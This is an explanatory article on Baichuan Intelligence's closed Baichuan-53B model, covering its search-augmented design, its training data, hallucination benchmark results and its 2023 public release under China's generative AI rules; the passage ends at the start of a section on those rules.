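# Baichuan-53B: a closed Chinese language model with search, and its clearance for public use in August 2023

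## Baichuan Intelligence and the release of its 53B model

Baichuan-53B is a large language model with 53 billion parameters. Baichuan Intelligence, a start-up in Beijing, announced it on 8 August 2023, four months after the company's founding. It was the company's third model and the first that outsiders could not download. People could use it only through Baichuan's own service, which searched the web when answering. The service opened to the public on 31 August, in the first group cleared under China's new rules for generative AI.

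### Language models, weights and access

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. It writes an answer by repeating that step, adding one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The computation depends on numbers inside the model called parameters, which engineers usually call weights once they have been trained. During training, the model predicts the next token across a very large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors.

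Baichuan-53B is a closed model. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a paper that tests what models know about population statistics, makes the usual distinction between open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can obtain, and closed models, whose parameters stay with the owner. Users reach a closed model only through an API, an interface that lets other software call the model, though many, including Baichuan-53B, also have a chat page. A company can run an open-weight model on its own machines and fine-tune it, meaning train it further on its own data. To use a closed model, the company sends text to the maker's servers and gets text back, and the maker can change or withdraw the model at any time.

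Baichuan's first two models are more accurately described as open-weight than "open-source", the term the press used in 2023. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) explains that weights alone do not let people fully study and modify a system if the developer withholds the data and code behind it. Baichuan described the training text of its first model as proprietary, and commercial users of its second needed written permission.

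### The company

Wang Xiaochuan founded Sogou, a Chinese search engine company, and ran it until October 2021, the month after it merged into the internet group Tencent. He and Ru Liyun, Sogou's former chief operating officer, announced Baichuan on 10 April 2023. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reported that the company had $50 million, mostly from Wang and his friends in the industry. Wang presented Baichuan as an attempt to build China's OpenAI, and he saw his background as an advantage because search was, in his words, "a business very close to large models".

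Much of the early team came from Sogou. Chen Weipeng, who had managed Sogou's search business, became the co-founder in charge of technology, and Hong Tao, Sogou's former marketing chief, joined in late July to run sales. Wang had planned to have 50 staff by the end of April. Pandaily's *Baichuan Unveils 3rd Large Model* reports that the company had 103 by the launch of the 53B model, with 70 to 80 percent working on the technical side.

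Wang also told reporters in August that the first round of financing had valued Baichuan at more than $500 million and that the next would value it at more than $1 billion. *Baichuan Intelligence releases third large model*, a short article by Li on the English pages of the Chinese outlet Jiemian, gives the first figure as US$500,000. This is evidently a slip, because the same article says the company started with $50 million in cash. The larger figure also fits the company's later fundraising. Li reported in *New unicorn is born* that a further round raised over $300 million from investors including Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi.

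### Two open models, then a closed one

In his founding statement, which TechNode (2023) summarised in April, Wang wrote that the company was already training a model with 50 billion parameters. Baichuan-53B probably came out of that work, although none of the launch coverage links the two. If it did, the company started on its large model before it released either of the small ones.

Baichuan Intelligence released its smaller models first. In April, Wang had talked of releasing a larger model, comparable to GPT-3.5, in June, but the model released that month was Baichuan-7B, with 7 billion parameters. The company's model card on the sharing site Hugging Face, *Baichuan-7B*, gives the training text as about 1.2 trillion tokens and permits commercial use, which Meta's LLaMA, the best-known open-weight model of the time, did not. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, the card reports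 that the company measured 42.8 for its 7B model and 27.4 for MOSS, a Chinese model with 16 billion parameters, which illustrates why parameter count is only a rough guide to quality.

Baichuan-13B, the company's second model, followed on 11 July. TechNode (2023) reported that in the announcement the company argued that China needed its own open-source ecosystem for large models, and Wang offered to work with other firms to build one. According to the model card, Baichuan Intelligence's *Baichuan-13B-Base*, the model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text and came in two versions. The Base version had only learned to continue text and was meant for developers to build on, while the Chat version had further training for conversation. Companies could use both commercially for free once Baichuan had granted permission by email.

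The company announced Baichuan-53B four weeks later. TechNode described it as the company's first closed-source model, aimed mainly at corporate clients and focused on generating text. A chat service built on it went into "internal testing" the same day, though journalists from Jiemian were able to try it. The company promised an API for September so that clients could connect the model to their own software.

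On 25 September, Baichuan opened an API for Baichuan2-53B, the successor to Baichuan-53B. Pandaily's *Baichuan AI Releases Baichuan2-53B, Expands into To B Field with OpenAPI* covers the launch ("To B" is Chinese business shorthand for selling to companies). By then, Baichuan-53B had been the company's leading closed model for 48 days.

### What it took to run each model

The step from 13 to 53 billion parameters also changed the hardware that a user would have needed. To generate text at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the model's parameters in fast memory, normally the memory of graphics processors, or GPUs. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, which is 2 bytes. The sum is then simple:

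- 13 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 26 billion bytes, or about 26 GB
- 53 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 106 billion bytes, or about 106 GB

*LLMs之Baichuan*, a Chinese developer's guide to the two open models, lists a measured 26.0 GB of GPU memory for the 13B model at 16 bits. The 106 GB for Baichuan-53B is an estimate from the rounded parameter count, assuming 16-bit storage. Both figures leave out the memory needed for intermediate results and for the text of the conversation so far. This memory grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users.

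Quantization, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits at some cost in precision, lowers the requirement:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-7B | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Baichuan-13B | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |
| Baichuan-53B | 106 GB | 53 GB | 26.5 GB |

The Nvidia 3090, a graphics card for gamers, has 24 GB of memory. Baichuan-13B is slightly too large for it at 16 bits but fits comfortably at 8. The company released 8-bit and 4-bit versions to fit on such cards, named the 3090 as a suitable one, and reported almost no loss of performance. A student or a small firm could therefore run the model on a single desktop computer.

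Baichuan-53B would not have fitted on that card even at 4 bits. At 16 bits it would have needed five of them, or two data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each, and somewhat more in practice. A medium-sized company or a university laboratory could obtain that hardware, but most individuals could not. Because Baichuan kept the weights, outsiders could not run the model themselves. The company had to supply the hardware for every user, and customers needed only an internet connection.

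Size alone does not explain why Baichuan-53B stayed closed, since Meta gave researchers access to the weights of LLaMA models with up to 65 billion parameters (about 130 GB at 16 bits). In *Baichuan 2*, the technical report on the company's next open models, Yang, Xiao and colleagues at Baichuan (2023) write that LLaMA's openness "significantly benefited" research.

### Why Baichuan kept the third model closed

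Wang said at the launch that all three models were primarily for businesses, with consumer products to come later. In consumer technology, a company may have to choose between open and closed, as with Android and iOS, but he thought business customers needed both kinds of model.

He was more specific about the benefits of openness. Baichuan was a latecomer, and competitors such as Zhipu AI and MiniMax already had a reputation. By late May, Chinese developers had released at least 79 models with more than a billion parameters. A new company could demonstrate its technical strength by publishing weights, since anyone could download the model and test it.

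This accounts for the two open models better than for the closed one. Pandaily's report of the event contains no separate reason for withholding the 53B weights, but the reason was probably commercial. Baichuan charged nothing for commercial use of the 7B and 13B models, so they brought it attention and contacts but no licence fees. By early September more than 200 companies had applied for licences, according to TMTPost's *Baichuan Intelligence Claims Its Product Surpasses Meta's Llama* (2023). A company can charge by use for a large model behind an API, and Pandaily dated the start of Baichuan's commercialisation to the opening of the API in September. If the 53B weights had been public and the licence had allowed it, any cloud provider with enough GPUs could have offered the same model.

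Baichuan Intelligence's own researchers, Yang and colleagues, complain that most leading models, including GPT-4, PaLM-2 and Claude, are closed, and that limited access to their parameters makes them hard to study or fine-tune. The complaint applies equally to Baichuan-53B, which the company also kept closed. Their report documents only the new 7B and 13B models.

Wang's business plan had three tiers. The top tier was companies with practical tasks for a model. Service firms in the middle tier would connect the model to each client's data and software, and model developers, including Baichuan, would work in the background. Wang considered the service firms essential because every enterprise has its own private data, integration is complex, and research is expensive.

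A prominent venture capitalist had recently told reporters that investors were sceptical of models for particular industries, because data gave such businesses little protection from competitors. Wang conceded that the ceiling for models for business use might not be high, but argued that the demand was more certain. His plan works with both closed and open models. A service firm can call a closed model through an API, or install an open one on the client's premises and fine-tune it there. A bank that will not send its records to an outside server has good reason to prefer the open model, while a company without GPU engineers will probably prefer the closed one. To that extent, his claim that business needs both is convincing.

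### The 80 percent forecast

Wang went further and predicted that open models would dominate. According to Pandaily, he said that 80 percent of companies would use them in future. The translation garbles his reason, but he seems to have meant that open models are compact and adaptable, whereas closed ones cannot be fitted well to many situations. According to TMTPost, he said that 80 percent of scenarios may use open models. This is a stronger claim, because a company that runs one open model and five closed ones counts towards the first figure but hardly towards the second. Neither version gives a date.

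On the weaker reading, he was close. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers adding AI to their applications. Worldwide, 79 percent used open models, and in Greater China 89 percent did. However, the survey covered developers rather than companies, and only 51 percent of those using open models ran them in production, compared with 63 percent of those using closed models. Half of all respondents used both kinds, which supports Wang's other argument.

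The evidence supports the stronger reading less well. Frost & Sullivan's *State of GenAI* (2025), which draws on a survey of 700 people responsible for technology in Chinese enterprises, puts open models at 44.4 percent of enterprise use in the first half of 2025. Outside China, usage is changing quickly. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers a service that routes requests from applications to many models. In June 2026, open-weight models handled 29 percent of the service's tokens, and about one in eight enterprise customers ran one in production. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that the share of tokens had reached 62 percent by 22 August, but cautions that one gateway is not the whole market. However, The Decoder reports a survey in which more than a third of companies preferred proprietary models, and that preference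 was growing.

Open-weight models received 29 percent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in June but accounted for less than 4 percent of spending, measured at list prices. A developer could therefore have a sound financial reason to keep its largest model closed, even if it is right that most customers would use open ones.

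## How the model used search to answer questions

### Why a model on its own gives stale answers

A language model's parameters stop changing when training ends. If the training text stops in spring 2023, the model contains nothing about events that August. It still answers questions about them, because it can always compute a likely next token, but the answer may be out of date or a plausible one assembled from similar events. Researchers call a fluent statement that is false or unsupported a hallucination. Models make similar errors about rare facts, because a detail that appears only once or twice in the training text has little effect on the parameters.

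In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Models with Retrieval-Augmented Techniques*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) write that researchers connected models to outside information because the models had outdated data and gaps in specialised subjects. In search augmentation, the system fetches documents when the user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. The model then computes P(answer | question, documents), the probability of an answer given the question and the documents, instead of P(answer | question). Search doesn't change the model's parameters, so any improvement has to come from the documents.

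Baichuan built a system of this kind around Baichuan-53B, but neither TechNode's *Chinese AI startup Baichuan rolls out third LLM in four months* (2023) nor Li's launch report describes it. The fullest account is in AiGC面试宝典's *百川智能baichuan7B、13B、53B、baichuan2 总结篇*, a set of Chinese study notes for AI job interviews. The notes cite no source for their passage on Baichuan-53B, and the copy in circulation contains garbled characters that suggest it was scanned. They give a second-hand version of the company's claims, in four steps.

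### From question to answer

An invented example, including what the system does with the question, shows how each step works. Suppose a user asks on 31 August 2023, the day the service opened, "Has India's lander reached the Moon, and when?" The correct answer is that Chandrayaan-3 landed on 23 August. Two earlier crashes on the Moon could confuse the system. Russia's Luna-25 probe crashed four days before that landing, and India's previous lander, from the Chandrayaan-2 mission, crashed in 2019.

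The system first assigns the user's question to one of 16 categories, which determines how it responds. According to the notes, this step relies on prompts, which are instructions to the model in ordinary language. It is unclear whether the model is prompted to do the sorting or whether each category has its own prompt. The category probably also determines whether the system searches, since a request for a poem needs no web results. Feng and colleagues treat deciding when to retrieve information as a research problem in itself.

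The lander question is a factual question about current events. If the system classifies it as general astronomy instead, it may skip the search. The model would then answer from its training text, written when the only Indian lander to have attempted a landing had crashed. The user could not tell that the system had misclassified the question.

The model then turned the question and its category into a search query. It learned what users with differently worded requests were looking for from sample questions and answers that people had annotated by hand. This mattered because, unlike people typing into a search box, chatbot users write long sentences, refer back to earlier messages and leave out dates.

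A good query here would be "India Moon landing August 2023", but the model could easily write a poor one, such as "Chandrayaan-2 landing", if Chandrayaan-2 was the latest mission in its training text. The model has to write the query without the knowledge that the search is supposed to supply. *SmartSearch* (2026), a Renmin University of China project on AI agents that search in several rounds, notes that poor queries often return irrelevant or misleading results and send the whole search in the wrong direction. The notes on Baichuan-53B mention only one round, which would have left no chance to correct a bad query.

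**Filtering the results.** The query brings back passages from the web and from a knowledge base, a store of reference material. A relevance model, separate from the language model, gives each passage a score, and the system discards the weak ones. For the lander question the scores might look like this (all of them invented):

| Passage | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| News report, 23 August 2023: Chandrayaan-3 lands | 0.95 |
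| News report, September 2019: India loses contact with its lander | 0.70 |
| News report, 20 August 2023: Luna-25 crashes | 0.55 |
| Knowledge-base entry on India's space agency | 0.40 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, three passages reach the language model, and two of them are about crashes. A cut-off of 0.8 leaves only the right one. But if the best passage for an obscure question scored 0.75, the same cut-off would exclude every passage, and the model would have to answer from memory.

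The filter is also necessary because a model's context window limits how much text it can process at once. The window is 4,096 tokens for Baichuan-7B and Baichuan-13B, but the notes don't include a figure for Baichuan-53B. Four web pages of about 1,000 tokens each would nearly fill a window of that size, leaving little room for the model's answer.

A relevant passage can still be false, since a fabricated report that Chandrayaan-3 had crashed would match the query as well as a true report of its landing. Dai, Yang and colleagues identify pervasive misinformation as a main difficulty for systems that retrieve from the open web in *Careful Queries, Credible Results*. Baichuan may also have scored the reliability of sources, but the notes mention only relevance.

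The language model receives the question with the remaining passages and writes a reply. Baichuan used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train it for this task. In the usual form of RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to write answers with high predicted ratings. According to the notes, Baichuan wanted the model to use the search results and give useful, up-to-date answers.

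In the example, the model should write that Chandrayaan-3 landed on 23 August 2023. It could still confuse two passages and give the date of the Russian crash, or report the 2019 failure from its training text even though the retrieved passage contradicts it. RLHF reduces such errors only if the people comparing answers notice them. A rater who does not open the sources may prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one.

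Errors accumulate across the four steps. If each step succeeded 95 percent of the time and failures were independent, all four would succeed in about 81 percent of cases (0.95⁴). The 95 percent figure is hypothetical, because Baichuan never published an error rate for any step. It also did not disclose the list of categories, the contents of the knowledge base, or the search index that supplied the results.

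The company also published no comparison of the model with and without search, so early impressions of it are hard to interpret. According to Pandaily, Jiemian reporters who tried the service found its logical reasoning strong on difficult questions about recent matters. Correct answers to such questions may depend more on the web pages the search found than on the model's own abilities.

### Preparing the training text

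Search helps with recent and rare facts, but the model's general knowledge and command of language come from training. The notes describe how Baichuan prepared the training text, but again give no figures.

Baichuan first graded its text by quality and sorted it by type to keep the standard high throughout pre-training, the long first stage of training.

A large-scale clustering system then grouped similar documents. The web contains many copies of the same press release, and training a model on all of them wastes computing time and gives that text too much weight. Comparing every pair of documents is impractical because a billion documents make about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. Clustering groups similar texts without comparing every pair. Engineers can then keep a few documents from a cluster of near-copies and all of them from a small cluster on a rare subject. According to the notes, the system worked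 at several levels of detail, which probably means it could match single passages as well as whole documents.

Finally, an algorithm automatically set the proportions of different tasks in the training material. The notes give the example of curriculum learning, which presents material in a planned order, typically from easy to hard. According to the notes, this made the data fit users' needs more precisely, but they do not explain how the algorithm measured those needs.

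Much of this continued the company's work on Baichuan-7B. For that model, according to the same notes, the company had filtered documents and sentences with hand-written rules and a model that scored quality. It removed duplicates with locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar texts the same short code so that a computer can find them quickly, and it set the mixture of data types automatically. Baichuan-53B seems to have added mainly the clustering, and perhaps the finer balancing of tasks.

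### What the search engineers brought with them

The notes list three technical advantages of Baichuan-53B: training data, search augmentation and alignment (training a model to follow users' wishes). They link the first two to the team's experience with search engines. Wang had made the same connection when he founded the company. At the launch, according to Pandaily, he added that people had forgotten that "search is also AI".

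Experience with search plausibly helped with several parts of the system. A search engine has to collect pages, recognise spam, remove near-copies, guess what a person means by a few words and rank the results. Those tasks correspond closely to the system's quality grading, clustering, search terms and relevance model. Search companies also routinely pay people to judge whether a result fits a query, much like Baichuan's hand annotation. Experience with search is less relevant to the last step, writing a faithful answer from several passages.

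Tencent had acquired Sogou's index with the rest of the company, so hiring people from Sogou did not give Baichuan the use of it. Baichuan must have bought search results from a provider, reached an agreement with one or crawled the web itself. The choice would have affected every answer about recent events, since the relevance model can only select from the pages the search returns.

### The September upgrade

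Baichuan reworked the search system within seven weeks of the launch. 环球网's *百川智能发布闭源大模型* (2023), a Chinese news report on the release of Baichuan2-53B, lists three upgraded components: understanding the intent of an instruction, intelligent search, and result enhancement. The company's description and the study notes both start with interpreting the request, then move to the search terms, and end with a more reliable answer. This shared order is the best available evidence that the notes reproduce the company's account of the earlier model.

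In the same announcement, Baichuan said that Baichuan2-53B had an original system for grading data by quality. According to the notes, Baichuan-53B already had one. The company may have improved the system or simply announced it again. Pandaily's English version does not make clear which, because its sentence on the system begins with Baichuan2-53B and ends with Baichuan-53B. Baichuan said that the better data and search had greatly reduced hallucinations, but neither report describes what the company changed in each component.

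### Searching a customer's own documents

In December 2023 Baichuan applied search augmentation to private documents. It released the Baichuan2-Turbo API on 19 December and added a search-augmented knowledge base, according to *百川智能*, the Chinese news site DoNews' index of its stories on the company. A business could now have the model answer from its own files. According to *百川*, Alibaba Cloud's documentation for the model, the purpose is to link the model to both specialist knowledge and the whole web.

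More is known about how this system found its passages. It combined two methods. In vector retrieval, a model turns each passage, and each question, into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then compares the question's list *q* with each passage's list *d*, commonly by computing

similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

which is close to 1 when the two point in the same direction. This can match "staff costs" with "spending on wages", although the phrases share no words. Sparse retrieval works on the words themselves and typically gives rare ones more weight. It is better at exact names, dates and product codes, which vector retrieval tends to blur. A company's files are full of both kinds of content, so there is good reason to use the methods together.

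KrASIA's *Baichuan says its new API can greatly reduce the cost of customizing* reports the company's finding that 95 percent of answers were accurate when both methods were combined. The system could also handle roughly 250 times as much text as before, with a recall accuracy of 95 percent (recall is the share of relevant passages that a search finds). The comparison seems to be with Baichuan2-192K, a model from October 2023 that could take in about 350,000 Chinese characters at once. If "192K" means 192,000 tokens, 250 times that is 48 million tokens.

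In this needle-in-a-haystack test, Baichuan hid a statement (the "needle") among 80 long financial documents from a 2023 competition and checked whether the system could retrieve it. This is a fair test of whether a system can find one fact in a large collection, but it is easier than most business questions because an inserted sentence tends to stand out from its surroundings and contains the whole answer. Explaining why a firm's margins fell over three years, for example, requires several passages and some judgement about which of them matter. Baichuan designed and ran the test itself, and by its own figures one answer in 20 was wrong.

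### Linking conclusions to evidence

Baichuan-53B chose its sources before it wrote an answer. Baichuan later worked on helping readers trace each statement to its source in M3 Plus, a medical model it released on 22 January 2026. M3 Plus uses a technique that Baichuan calls "evidence anchoring", which links each conclusion in an answer to a specific passage in a medical paper so that a doctor can check whether the passage supports the conclusion.

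DoNews gives the company's hallucination rate for M3 Plus as 2.6 percent. Its successor, M4, released in June, kept evidence anchoring and has a rate of 3.3 percent. Either the company measured the two models differently or M4 hallucinates slightly more often. DoNews' *百川智能发布医疗大模型Baichuan-M4，多项评测全球第一* (2026), which carries a notice that an AI model wrote it, gives M4's citation precision as 90.0. If that is a percentage, about one citation in ten fails.

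A model can cite a real passage that does not apply to the patient. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on 1,536 items written by physicians, and tied each medical claim in its marking scheme to a passage in a source text. The models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1 on knowledge of guidelines, but only between 0.182 and 0.447 on real laboratory cases. In those cases, they averaged 0.770 for picking out the clinical information and 0.165 for matching it to the right evidence.

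M4 apparently ranked first overall on this benchmark, according to 钛媒体's *百川M4接入山东省级医疗AI平台完成私有化部署* (2026), a brief on TMTPost's Chinese site. The brief also reports that Shandong province has connected M4 to a medical AI platform as the model responsible for evidence. But we can infer little from the ranking about how often M4 finds the right evidence for a particular patient, because the best of the ten models in the paper scored less than half of the available marks on real cases.

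## What the model could do, and how well this was tested

### The claims at the launch

Wang Xiaochuan presented Baichuan-53B as especially good at language. According to Pandaily, he highlighted its abilities in abstraction, analogy and association, and told reporters, "Our model is at the forefront in the field of humanities". He had already said in an April interview, when he founded the company, that logic was not an advanced ability and that the higher forms of human intelligence were analogy and abstraction, such as sorting things into categories. He thought ChatGPT did this quite well.

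A month after the launch, TMTPost wrote that the model's writing had reached "a relatively high level in the industry". The article covers a Baichuan press event and mentions no test, so the judgement probably came from the company.

Baichuan could have tested these abilities by having judges compare essays without knowing which model wrote them, and by using analogy questions with agreed answers, but it seems to have published no such results. "The forefront" could also mean either first place or a place among the better models.

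Journalists from Jiemian who tried the service at the launch praised its logical reasoning. Pandaily gives their trial one sentence, and Li's English summary for Jiemian does not mention it. A trial like this can show that a service works and gives coherent answers, but it reveals little about how often the answers are wrong. A model that fails one question in four still has about a 6 percent chance of answering ten in a row correctly (0.75¹⁰). There is also no sign that the journalists put the same questions to a rival model.

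### No scores for Baichuan-53B

Benchmarks are standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. At the launch, Wang called two Chinese benchmark rankings, SuperCLUE and one from Fudan University, relatively fair. He also said that Baichuan-13B matched Meta's first LLaMA model in English and led Chinese models in Chinese. He gave no score for the 53B model, and no benchmark result or technical report clearly about it seems to have appeared since.

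The company did publish detailed results for Baichuan2-7B and Baichuan2-13B, the open-weight models it released on 6 September 2023. It is tempting to treat these as a minimum for Baichuan-53B, which was at least four times as large. However, the figures in the technical report by Yang and colleagues show why that would be a mistake:

| Benchmark | Baichuan-13B | Baichuan2-7B | Baichuan2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
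| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 52.4 | 54.0 | 58.1 |
| CMMLU (Chinese general knowledge) | 55.3 | 57.1 | 62.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 26.8 | 24.5 | 52.8 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 11.6 | 18.3 | 17.1 |

Baichuan2-7B beat the older Baichuan-13B on four of the report's eight benchmarks, including three of those above, with about half the parameters. Baichuan2-13B scored almost twice as high as Baichuan-13B in maths. The new models were trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for Baichuan-13B. Baichuan never disclosed the figure for Baichuan-53B, which may have been better than Baichuan2-13B at everything, or may have been worse at maths. These scores are for models working without search, whereas Baichuan-53B's users got answers from a model and a search system together.

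Yang and colleagues also fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts how good a model will be from the amount of computation spent on training it:

L = a × Cᵇ + L∞

Here C is the computation, L is the model's final error in predicting the next token, and L∞ is the error that would remain however much computation was added. The team estimated *a*, *b* and L∞ from small models with 10 million to 3 billion parameters, and the formula then accurately predicted the errors of Baichuan2-7B and Baichuan2-13B.

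Extending the curve to Baichuan-53B would require its training compute, C, which depends on the undisclosed number of training tokens. The curve also applies to models trained on Baichuan 2's data, which may have differed from Baichuan-53B's. Even a correct value for the loss, L, would not translate directly into an exam score.

### Baichuan2-53B and its claim to the fewest hallucinations

The company released Baichuan2-53B, its sixth model, on 25 September 2023. It announced improvements in mathematics, logical reasoning and hallucination, which suggests that it saw these as the weaker points of Baichuan-53B.

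Pandaily's article on the release calls Baichuan2-53B "the large model with the lowest hallucination problem in China", but gives no figure, test or source for this. The Chinese report in 环球网 (Huanqiu) is otherwise very similar, but it presents the improvements as the company's own claims and does not say that the model ranks first. The ranking claim probably came from Baichuan's publicity, though neither article establishes this.

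Two groups of Chinese researchers soon published tests that bear on it.

### HalluQA: a close second

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models*, put 450 questions to 24 models. They called the test HalluQA. It has three parts:

- **Misleading questions (175)** invite the model to repeat a popular falsehood. One asks what kind of tree grows on the Moon. In Chinese legend it is an osmanthus, and the correct answer is that nobody has found any plants there.
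- **Harder misleading questions (69)** contain a trap. One asks which of two courier companies is faster, but one of the companies doesn't exist.
- **Knowledge questions (206)** ask for specific facts, such as the event that led to the Battle of Yiling in the third century.

The questions are adversarial, meaning the researchers chose them because models got them wrong. For instance, they kept a knowledge question only if ChatGPT and a Chinese model called Puyu each failed it in at least three of five attempts. GPT-4 then checked every answer five times against a list of correct ones, and the majority verdict was used. A refusal counted as a hallucination unless the question had no answer.

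Eighteen of the 24 models gave acceptable answers to fewer than half of the questions. Baichuan2-53B came second overall, behind Baidu's ERNIE-Bot. The figures are percentages of answers without hallucinations:

| Model | Search | Misleading | Misleading, harder | Knowledge | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-Bot | yes | 70.9 | 46.4 | 75.7 | 69.3 |
| Baichuan2-53B | yes | 59.4 | 43.5 | 84.0 | 68.2 |
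| GPT-4 | no | 76.0 | 58.0 | 32.0 | 53.1 |
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | no | 61.7 | 24.6 | 32.0 | 42.4 |

On these figures Baichuan2-53B did not have the lowest hallucination rate in China, but the gap is only five questions out of 450. GPT-4, which judged the answers, was not accurate enough to rank the models on such a small gap. Cheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with their own on 100 answers from each of six models. The verdicts matched on 93.5 percent of answers on average, but on only 86 percent of Baichuan's, the lowest figure of the six. The researchers suggest Baichuan's distinctive style of answering may be the reason.

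The result for knowledge questions is clearer. Baichuan2-53B answered 173 of the 206 correctly, 17 more than ERNIE-Bot and more than any other model. Search explains much of this. The four models that Cheng and colleagues classed as using search averaged about 75 percent on knowledge questions, while the 12 chat models without it averaged 27 percent. On the ordinary misleading questions, the averages were almost equal, at 63 and 61 percent. A web search can find the cause of an ancient battle, but it helps less when the question rests on a false assumption.

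The test also favoured search. The researchers chose knowledge questions that models answering from memory got wrong, and checked that an outside source supported each answer. The gap between 75 and 27 percent is therefore larger than it would be for ordinary questions. Baichuan-53B scored 52 points higher than Baichuan's 13B chat model on the knowledge questions and slightly lower on ordinary misleading questions. Search would produce this pattern, but the two models also differ in size.

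It is unclear which 53B model Cheng and colleagues tested. Their results table lists Baichuan2-53B, but their table comparing GPT-4 with human judges lists "Baichuan53B". They collected the answers by hand from Baichuan's website because, they write, no API was available. Yet Baichuan opened the API on the day it released Baichuan2-53B. The researchers may not have had access to it, or they may have collected at least some answers before 25 September, when the website still ran Baichuan-53B. The label in the results table is the best guide, so the scores belong to Baichuan2-53B unless other evidence turns up. If that label is wrong, they are the only known outside measurement of Baichuan-53B.

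### UHGEval: close to guessing

For *UHGEval*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2023) collected Chinese news articles from 2015 to 2017, gave the openings to five language models and let each continue the story freely. GPT-4 and human annotators with journalism degrees then marked the invented details. This produced 5,141 continuations containing errors that the models had made without being prompted to.

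The researchers used this material to test 11 models, among which they list the 53-billion-parameter version of Baichuan 2. In one task, each model had to choose between a continuation with hallucinations and one without. Baichuan2-53B was right 54.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The best model, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, was right 60.4 percent of the time.

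In another task, the model had to decide whether a single continuation contained a hallucination. Baichuan2-53B scored 50.8 percent, but it gave a valid answer in only 1,478 cases, while several other models gave 5,130. Refusals to discuss political news may explain some of the gap. With about seven in ten answers missing, the score is a poor guide to how the model would have done on the full set.

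Baichuan2-53B came third among the eight Chinese models on the choice task, less than a tenth of a point behind Qwen-14B. The leader, Xinyu2-70B, had been trained on Chinese news and came from two organisations that helped build the test, one of them the Xinhua news agency. It was released in October, after Baichuan's claim. On general news, which covers subjects such as society, culture and weather, Baichuan2-53B had the highest score of all 11 models, 56.3 percent.

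These tasks measure whether a model can recognise another model's errors, not how often it makes its own. A third task came closer to measuring that by having each model continue the articles itself. The researchers extracted the keywords from each continuation and counted how many appeared in the rest of the real article. The share was 26.5 percent for Baichuan2-53B and 25.5 percent for Baichuan2-13B. The remaining keywords were not necessarily false, because some could be true details that the journalist left out.

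It is unclear whether the model could search during the test. It probably could not, because search should have let it find many of the original articles, yet its score was close to what guessing would give. A lack of search would also make this result consistent with HalluQA, where the model's clear lead was on the questions that search helped most.

Together, the tests support the claim that in autumn 2023 Baichuan's service was among the best in China at answering factual questions, probably in large part because of search. This claim is narrower than the one in Pandaily.

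### How old these scores are

The field has changed so much since 2023 that none of these results is a guide to current models. Epoch AI's *Baichuan2-13B* places the smaller open-weight model on an index that combines many benchmarks. Baichuan2-13B ranked 13th of the 23 models tracked at its release and later 228th of 248, with a score of 92 against the leader's 173. Baichuan2-53B would have ranked differently, but it was up against the same models.

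Hallucination rates are harder to compare over time. Baichuan2-53B failed 32 percent of HalluQA's questions, while Baichuan reports a hallucination rate of 3.3 percent for its medical model M4. Some of that difference must be real progress, but HalluQA is adversarial and the M4 figure comes from a different test. Measuring the improvement would require running both models on the same questions.

### Larger models, then medicine

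Baichuan soon moved on from its 53B models. In *Chinese AI start-up Baichuan claims to beat Anthropic, OpenAI*, Jiang reports that Baichuan claimed its long-text model of October 2023, Baichuan2-192K, surpassed Anthropic's Claude 2 in answer quality and in understanding long texts. According to KrASIA, Baichuan's model could take in about 4.4 times as much text as Claude 2.

TMTPost had reported in September that a model with a trillion parameters would follow by the end of the year. That figure may be a mistranslation. Chinese units for large numbers are easy to mistranslate, and the same article says Baichuan 2 was trained on up to 26 trillion tokens, ten times the true figure. Baichuan 3, which the company released on 29 January 2024, had more than 100 billion parameters. If that was the model Wang meant, it was a month late.

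The company also turned towards medicine with Baichuan 3. For the model's training, it assembled more than 100 billion tokens of medical text, including research papers, patient records and textbooks, according to Huanqiu's *百川智能发布超千亿大模型Baichuan 3* (2024). Another general model, Baichuan 4, followed, along with a consumer assistant called Baixiaoying.

In 2025, after what TMTPost called "months of silence", the company released Baichuan-M2, a medical model that hospitals could run on their own machines. With quantization it fitted on a single Nvidia 4090, a gaming card, and Baichuan put the hardware cost at about $1,400. M2 was also open-weight, so for customers with private data the company had returned to the approach of its first two models. M3 Plus and M4 followed.

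Baichuan does not seem to have announced when it switched off Baichuan-53B. The model probably left the public chat service in autumn 2023, when Baichuan2-53B replaced it, and it is very unlikely that anyone outside the company can use it now. Researchers with a copy of Baichuan-13B can still run HalluQA on that model, but only the company could run it on Baichuan-53B, provided it has kept the weights.

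## What the rules required before the service could open to the public

Baichuan-53B's chat service was in limited testing for its first 23 days. Opening it to everyone in mainland China brought it under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, a week after the model's launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, issued the measures jointly with six other central bodies, including the ministries of public security and education.

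### Who the Measures cover

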